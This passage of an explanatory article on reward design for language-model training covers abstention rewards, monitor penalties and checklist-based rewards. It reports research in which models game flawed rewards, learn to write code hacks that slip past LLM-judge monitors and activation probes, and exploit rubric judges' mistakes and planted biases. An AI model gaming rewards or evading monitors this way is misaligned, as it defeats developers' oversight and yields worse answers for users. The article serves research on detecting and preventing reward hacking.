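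Changing the reward mattered more than asking the model to think about uncertainty. When the researchers told the ordinary model to analyze its doubts before stating its confidence, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without that analysis, the Brier-trained model's error rose to 0.09, still far below the ordinary model's.

### What the reward does with "I don't know"

The retrieval-based reward and ordinary benchmark grading are both binary, but they score abstention differently. Chen and colleagues' retrieval-based reward gave "I don't know" a full point because it contains no false statement, and training on it made a model more honest. A typical benchmark gives "I don't know" zero, which encourages guessing.

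Suppose a model answers a question four times. One answer is right, two are wrong, and one is "I don't know". After normalization, the advantages are as follows.

| Reward | Right answer | "I don't know" | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right answer, 0 otherwise | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1 for no false statement, 0 otherwise | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 for right, 0 for abstaining, −3 for wrong | +1.26 | +0.70 | −0.98 |

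Of the two binary rewards, benchmark grading pushes the model away from saying "I don't know" and the retrieval-based reward pushes it toward saying so. If none of the four answers had been right, benchmark grading would have had no effect, and the retrieval-based reward would have pushed the model harder toward abstaining.

Full credit for abstaining creates the opposite problem. A model that is 60% sure earns 0.6 on average by answering and 1 by saying "I don't know", so training on the reward alone would lead it never to answer. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues relied on a second term in the training objective, the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting behavior. When the penalty was too weak, the model earned its reward with short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty fixed this.

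With a suitable penalty, the model declined mainly questions it would otherwise have gotten wrong. On PopQA, a test of obscure facts, the 8-billion-parameter model's share of wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, and it declined to answer 55% of the questions. (The drop is 44.4 percentage points, or 62%, though the paper's abstract calls it a 44.4% reduction.) The share of questions it answered correctly fell only from about 20% to 18%. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

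Developers can also give partial credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues show that giving 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer. In group-normalized training, the two rules give identical advantages because normalization removes any shift or rescaling of the rewards. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) tested partial credit in training and found that moderate amounts substantially reduced wrong answers without severe losses in performance, particularly in larger models.

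Under the Brier-based reward, a guess with a 20% chance of being right still earns 0.04 on average if the model states its confidence honestly, so the model gains nothing by abstaining. Because each answer comes with a confidence level, the developer can choose later which answers to show. This works better than a fixed credit for abstention when the acceptable risk varies, as it does between a trivia question and a question about an acetaminophen dose, but only where the confidence is well calibrated.

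### Penalizing what a monitor flags

Developers can add a monitor to training to catch reward hacking that the main reward misses. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers built three tasks with known flaws in the reward. In coding, a loophole let wrong solutions pass the tests. In medical chat, the model earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. In biography writing, the reward gave too much weight to the number of factual claims, whether or not they were true.

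LLM judges graded each answer for reward hacking from 0 to 10, and the researchers used thresholds to turn the grades into flags. They had to set the thresholds separately for each judge and task, aiming to flag at most 5% of honest answers.

| Task | Judge | Lowest grade flagged | Hacks caught | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Kimi K2.5 | 1 | 87% | 5% |
| Coding | Qwen3 235B | 3 | 67% | 4% |
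| Coding | GLM 5.1 | 4 | 67% | 4% |
| Coding | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10 | 84% | 11% |
| Medical chat | Qwen3 235B | 7 | 14% | 3% |
| Biography | Qwen3 235B | 10 | 29% | 25% |

All the judges used the same written scale, in which 5 means a mixture of genuine effort and behavior aimed at the evaluation. But a grade of 3 from one judge was enough for a flag, while another judge gave 11% of honest code a 10. A developer who copied a threshold from one judge to another would get a very different monitor.

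In the coding task, the researchers first penalized the model by a fixed amount whenever the monitor flagged an answer. Most runs still ended in reward hacking. The model learned to write hacks that looked more innocent to the judge, and the judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the runs they examined. Three judges not used in training lost 30% to 34% of their accuracy on the same answers. Averaging several judges would therefore offer less protection than one would expect from their number.

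Tests with simulated monitors show that much of this failure came from bias. The researchers made these monitors by reversing some of the true labels at random, so the errors had no pattern for the model to exploit. Simulated monitors that were only 70% or 90% accurate did at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy.

The reward for each strategy helps explain the 90% result. Passing the tests earned 3 points, valid code earned 0.5, and a flag subtracted 3. A hack had a 90% chance of being flagged, so it earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt with a 35% chance of success and a 10% chance of being flagged earned 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. Honest attempts don't keep this advantage under a real monitor with the same initial accuracy, because the model can find the kinds of hack the monitor tends to miss.

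The four judges had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones generally lost less of it during training, so accuracy before training was a poor way to choose a judge. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before grading improved Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

### How much the model learns about the monitor

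Wong and colleagues also compared a fixed penalty, a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, and screening, which removes flagged answers from training without penalizing them. They tested each method with LLM judges and with activation probes, which are small classifiers applied to the model's internal activations.

If one hack gets a suspicion score of 8 and another gets 6, a proportional penalty penalizes the second less, so it rewards the model for looking less suspicious even when both hacks are equally bad. A fixed penalty treats them alike unless the threshold falls between the two scores. Screening doesn't push the model toward or away from either hack. So the detail that makes graded scores useful to a human reviewer can also help a model learn to avoid detection.

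The experiments partly confirm this. Penalties that made up a larger part of the reward suppressed more hacking, and weak ones failed to stop it. With probes, however, larger penalties were also weakly correlated with more evasion. In the most extreme setting, a proportional penalty at double weight, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave only incorrect answers. The judges' scores varied too little to test the relationship properly.

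Screening stopped the model from changing its activations to evade a probe. But hacks that the probe had missed from the start still spread, because they remained in the training data and kept earning rewards. Screening did not help with LLM judges.

Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. Hacking took over in every unmonitored run on the hard coding problems, where the model initially solved 20%, but in only 60% of runs on an easier set, where it initially solved 49%. Group normalization would lead us to expect this, because an exploit on a hard problem may be the only one of 16 answers to earn a high reward, which gives it a very large advantage. If half the honest attempts also pass, the exploit gains little over them.

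The researchers then combined these lessons in the other two tasks, using easier problems, lower thresholds, a more capable judge, and screening with the probes. In medical chat, both kinds of monitor reduced hacking by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the flaw. Medical accuracy fell slightly with the probe but not with the judge.

The medical probe's threshold would be unusable in a review queue because it flagged 48% of honest answers while catching 75% of hacks. Each false alarm would take up a reviewer's time, whereas in screening it only removes one training example out of many. A developer who uses one monitor for both purposes should therefore store the scores and set a separate threshold for each.

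In biography writing, the flawed reward had taught the model to pack its answers with invented details. The share of its claims that were supported fell from 23% to 11%, while its score for detail more than tripled. The original judge didn't help. The improved judge reduced hacking by 86 percentage points, mainly because of the lower threshold and the more capable model. The improved probe reduced it by only 9 points. It had caught 68% of hacks in tests before training, but only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

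All these results come from one small model that answered without written reasoning, and a larger model might find subtler ways around a monitor. The researchers also knew which flaw they were looking for in each task and used labeled examples of it to set the judges' thresholds. A developer facing an unknown flaw would have no such examples until someone noticed the first hacks.

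## Adding many yes/no checks into one score

Developers can also combine the formats by breaking one broad judgment into specific yes/no questions, having a judge answer each one, and adding up the weighted answers. Practitioners call the list of questions a rubric or a checklist. A reviewer can audit each answer as easily as a flag, and the total has many levels.

### Five checks on the painkiller answers

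Suppose a developer writes five checks for the acetaminophen question. Assume both friendly answers explain how to space the doses, and the dangerous one also mentions cold remedies.

| Check | Weight | Clear | Curt | Incomplete | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the daily limit as 4 grams (veto) | 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Warns that cold remedies may contain the drug | 3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
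| Says how to space the doses | 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Explains the advice instead of just listing it | 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Has a friendly tone | 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Weighted share passed | | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Score with the veto | | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |

If $c_j$ is 1 when an answer passes check $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the check's weight, the score is

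$$S = v \cdot \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $v$ is 0 if the answer fails a veto check and 1 otherwise. Without the veto, the dangerous answer passes enough other checks to tie with the incomplete one. A larger weight on the dose would break the tie, but only a veto guarantees that no number of small merits can make up for a lethal dose.

### Why ten weak checks can make a reliable total

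Suppose each verdict depends partly on the answer's quality and partly on error. The check's reliability $\rho$ is the share of the variance in its verdicts that comes from quality. When a developer adds $K$ checks, the quality part is the same in all of them, so its variance grows with $K^2$. Independent errors partly cancel, so their variance grows only with $K$. The reliability of the total is therefore

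$$R_K = \frac{K^2\rho}{K^2\rho + K(1-\rho)} = \frac{K\rho}{1+(K-1)\rho},$$

which psychologists know as the Spearman-Brown formula. Ten checks with a reliability of 0.2 each reach 2/2.8, or 0.71. A single overall rating would need a reliability of 0.71 by itself to do as well.

The result depends on the errors being independent, but a judge swayed by an answer's confident tone may be too lenient on every check. Psychologists call this a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in 12 LLM judges that scored essays on several traits. The correlation between a judge's errors on different traits averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. Human raters also show the effect. On two sets of essays that allowed a direct comparison, no LLM judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters.

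If a quarter of each check's error is shared in this way, the variance of the ten-check total has 20 parts quality, 20 parts shared bias and 6 parts independent error. Its true reliability is 20/46, or 0.43. Adding more checks can't raise it above 0.5, because the variance from shared bias grows as fast as the variance from quality. The shared bias also makes the checks agree with each other more, so a developer who estimated $\rho$ from that agreement would get 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the formula would give a reliability of 0.87.

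Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found this pattern with real verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged short science answers against ten-item checklists for which the correct verdicts were known. It got 4.7% of items wrong, nearly always by accepting something the answer didn't contain. Independent errors at that rate would have lowered the checklist's reliability coefficient from 0.523 to about 0.470. The actual coefficient was 0.522, because the judge's errors clustered within answers and questions. In simulations with the same error rate, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. Developers therefore need some verdicts they know to be correct to measure a judge's accuracy, because this coefficient doesn't measure it.

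The formula also assumes all the checks measure the same quality. Dose and friendliness are different qualities, so a low correlation between them doesn't mean either verdict is wrong.

Judging each check in a separate call reduces the halo effect. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with experts who had checked whether 250 answers followed instructions. When GPT-4o answered all the checks in one call, it tended to answer "yes", and its scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.167 with the experts' scores. With a separate call for each check, the correlation was 0.464. *RubricEval* (2026) also found separate calls more accurate, though a ten-item checklist then requires ten calls.

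Yes/no questions don't remove differences in strictness either. In *Autorubric* (2026), two LLM judges disagreed on 600 of 2,793 verdicts, and in 75% of those Gemini 3 Flash passed an answer that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI used this design in safety training to get detailed control over how a model refuses (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*). Human raters had been filling gaps in their instructions with their own preferences. For example, when a user was considering self-harm, some raters favored answers that gave a US hotline number, which would not help people in other countries.

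The researchers wrote yes/no statements such as "contains a short apology" and "contains judgmental language". An LLM grader estimated the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement was true of an answer, and a weighted sum of these probabilities was added to the ordinary reward model's score:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{model}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i.$$

The researchers generated answers whose correct order they already knew, such as a good refusal, a preachy refusal and an answer with forbidden content. They then fitted the weights to reproduce that order instead of choosing them by hand. People labeled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions. The grader's average accuracy on the statements rose from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest.

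The new method scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with willingness to answer harmless requests, while training on human safety feedback scored 91.7. The two were about equally safe, but the human-feedback model refused many more harmless requests. A model trained only to be helpful, with no safety training, scored 95.8, so the new method's advantage over it was much smaller on this measure.

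### Rubrics as Rewards

OpenAI's statements covered a few kinds of refusal. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to open-ended questions in medicine and science, with a different checklist for every question. An LLM read an expert-quality reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 checks, each labeled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively.

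The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with several different rewards, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and compared the results. The table shows scores on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, each with its own physician-written checklist.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating, 1–10 | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rating guided by a checklist, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
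| Rating guided by a checklist, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rating guided by a checklist that people wrote | 34.8% |

The checklist and the reference answer each added about 8 points alone, and together they added about 12. But none of these rewards adds up yes/no answers. In the three checklist rows, the judge read the checklist and then gave one overall rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, which Gunjal and colleagues call potentially brittle. The experiment is therefore good evidence that it helps to tell a judge what to look for, but weaker evidence that it helps to record the judgment as separate flags.

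HealthBench also favors models trained on checklists, because it grades with checklists, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. But checklist training also raised scores on a multiple-choice science test by up to a relative 7% more than training on plain ratings did, so some of the benefit extended beyond checklist grading.

### Who writes the checks and sets the weights

Physicians wrote HealthBench's roughly 48,000 checks, but most training sets are too large for experts to write all the checks. In the table above, checks that an LLM wrote from reference answers did as well as checks written by people. Checks that it wrote without reference answers did worse, and a fixed list of generic checks such as "the response is concise" also did poorly.

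In that study, the weights mattered less than which checks were included. Removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential checks lowered it to 34.9%.

A weighted sum also gives the same reward to any two answers with equal totals, even if one passed the hard checks and the other the easy ones. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with a version of the latent-score model. An answer of quality $z$ passes check $j$ with probability $\Phi(a_j(z - b_j))$, where $b_j$ is the check's difficulty and $a_j$ is how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. The reward is the value of $z$ that best fits all the verdicts. Across four datasets, this raised the share of checks passed by 1.7 points over the weighted sum, with one training run per method. Judging only the most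 informative half of the checks gave nearly the same result as the weighted sum with all of them.

These learned parameters measure how informative a verdict is about overall quality, not how important it is. The model also assumes that errors on different checks are independent once quality is known, so a halo effect undermines it, as it does the Spearman-Brown calculation.

### Checklists against overall scores

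Comparisons from 2026 don't show that checklists always agree with people better than overall ratings do. In Huynh and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's overall ratings from 1 to 5 had a correlation of 0.536 with experts' overall ratings, higher than the 0.464 for checks answered separately. For Llama-3.1-70B, the correlations were 0.470 and 0.445. The researchers compared each format with human judgments in the same format, so the correlations for ratings and checks have different reference points. The experts' own overall ratings and checklist scores had a correlation of only about 0.54, perhaps because an unweighted share of checks passed counts a minor instruction as much as a crucial one.

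The choice of what to check can matter more than whether to use checks at all. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026), judges decided whether a reference fully supported an answer, with omissions counting against the answer. On one set of 400 answers, half of them incomplete, GPT-4.1 was right 72% of the time when it made an overall judgment. Its accuracy fell to 57% when it checked each claim in the answer, because an incomplete answer can consist entirely of true claims. Checking whether the answer covered each claim in the reference raised accuracy to 93%. The incomplete painkiller answer would likewise pass any check of its claims and fail only a check that mentions cold remedies.

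Zhang made the test by deleting half of the reference's content, which partly explains the 93%. On a sample of 60 answers that Zhang labeled by a looser standard, checking an answer's claims did slightly better than judging the answer overall. Checking claims also did at least as well on answers that repeated common misconceptions.

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) separated the content of the checks from their format. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade security reports, some correct and some with planted flaws, using the same checks presented in three ways. A report passed only if it met every check. The table shows the share of correct reports that passed.

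| Checks | Yes/no list | One paragraph | Each scored 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 written by the researchers | 96% | 98% | 96% |
| 12 written by a model | 4% | 4% | 8% |

All six versions caught every flawed report. The model-written checks failed good reports because they required things that weren't part of the task, such as advice on fixing each problem. Writing the checks as a list or as a paragraph made almost no difference here, but it mattered on a set of answers based on retrieved documents. There, ten checks passed 41% of the faithful answers as a list and 75% as a paragraph. The judge apparently overlooked a single borderline failure when it read the checks together as a paragraph, whereas with the list, an answer had to pass every check.

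Checklists make LLM judges agree more closely with each other. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), replacing free-form scores with a fixed checklist raised the correlation between judges from 0.35 to 0.82, but the study didn't measure agreement with human experts. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric's wording can increase consensus among LLM judges without increasing their agreement with people.

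### When a model learns the checklist

A model trained on a checklist can exploit it by fooling the judge, or by satisfying the checks while its answers get worse in other ways. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied both in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions and had three stronger models re-judge its answers.

When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the model increasingly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Early in medical training, all three stronger judges rejected 39% of the model's newly passed checks, and by the end they rejected 65%. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. In a third of all wrong passes, the check required two things and the judge accepted only one. A check that an answer "gives the limit and warns about cold remedies" should therefore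 be split into two checks.

A stronger judge didn't solve the second problem. The three stronger models compared the original medical model with the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B. They preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when they had the checklist, but preferred the original on 78% when they didn't. On 7-point scales, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

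About 90% of the checklists' weight was for things an answer should contain, and only 9% was for errors or content it should avoid. The facts that belong in an answer about acetaminophen are easy to list, but nobody can list every false or distracting sentence a model might add. The trained model's answers became longer and contained more claims, including more wrong ones. This evidence is correlational, and the judges without checklists were also language models. Their preference for the shorter answers is still striking because LLM judges usually favor wordy ones.

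### A judge with a planted bias

In ordinary training, nobody can observe how much of a rising score is real improvement. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made it measurable by planting the bias themselves. They model the judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's true quality, $B$ is the judge's bias and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Reward hacking means that the average of $B$ rises during training while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls.

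The researchers used one judge's checklist score as a stand-in for true quality. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 to answers with a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a certain layout. They trained Qwen3-4B on the total in eight runs with one bias each, and hacking appeared in six of them.

| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step when hacking began | Detector's estimate |
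|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was rarer in good answers. Features that were about as common in good answers as in poor ones took hold early, while self-praise, which was much more common in poor answers, took hold late. One explanation is that training for quality initially suppresses a feature that accompanies poor answers. Six runs are too few to rule out other differences between the biases as the cause.

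The hacking also hurt the models' performance on HealthBench. The score before health training was 42.8. Training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. With the other two biases, it rose only slightly, to 43.2 and 44.4.

For the last column, an LLM agent searched the training logs for the point where hacking began. It could see the prompts, answers, checklists and total scores, but not the separate bonus. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the layout run, where hacking began gradually and the researchers' own range for the onset was steps 301 to 443. General-purpose coding agents were off by 33 to 70 steps on average, and simpler monitors that examined steps in isolation missed hacking in three of the six runs. The result is promising for judges with one conspicuous bias, but a real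 judge has many overlapping biases. Hacking also occurred in all six runs, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Vetoes, held-out checks and revised rubrics

A veto stops a model from making up for a known serious fault with strengths elsewhere, but every veto also rejects some good answers by mistake. If ten veto checks each wrongly fail 5% of good answers, and their errors are independent, only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of good answers pass all ten. Asgari and colleagues found that one model-written rubric passed 6% of correct reports when no failed checks were allowed and 69% when one was. Developers could allow one failure among the ordinary checks and keep the veto for serious faults such as a lethal dose.

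Another remedy is to use only part of the checklist at a time. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, randomly left out 30% to 50% of the checks at each training step, using the same subset for all answers to a prompt so that their rewards stayed comparable. They evaluated Qwen3 models with a stronger judge that wasn't used in training. On science questions, that judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 67.5% and fell to about 46% under ordinary training. With half the checks left out, it peaked at 69.8% and ended near 53%. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, and on medical questions its advantage late in training was only 2 points.

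Near-duplicate checks weaken the method. If each check has a 50% chance of being left out, two checks for the same thing are both left out only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested leaving out similar checks as a group, which improved the results further.

Under dropout, every check still counts at some point, but a developer can instead keep some checks out of training entirely and use them only for testing. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the model trained with the weak judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, which exposed the hacking. The model trained with the strong judge kept improving on HealthBench, even though judges without a checklist preferred the original model. Held-out checks can't reveal that an answer has become bloated or less accurate if they too mostly reward it for what it includes.

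Developers can also revise the rubric, either before training, as *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes, or when they notice a new exploit. Asking a model to review the rubric without human labels is risky. When Claude Opus repeatedly revised Asgari and colleagues' hand-written checks, it added requirements that weren't in the task, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. The researchers then accepted revisions only if they held up on labeled examples and preserved the checks learned from human labels. This kept 9 of 10 drifting rubrics within 5 points of their original quality.

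One of those label-taught checks was deliberately open-ended and tested whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. It caught every report that omitted a problem the rubric's author hadn't anticipated. When unsupervised review deleted the check as vague, the catch rate fell to between 8% and 25%. An open-ended check covers qualities missing from the list by having the judge look for them, so it brings back some of the broad judgment the checklist was meant to replace.
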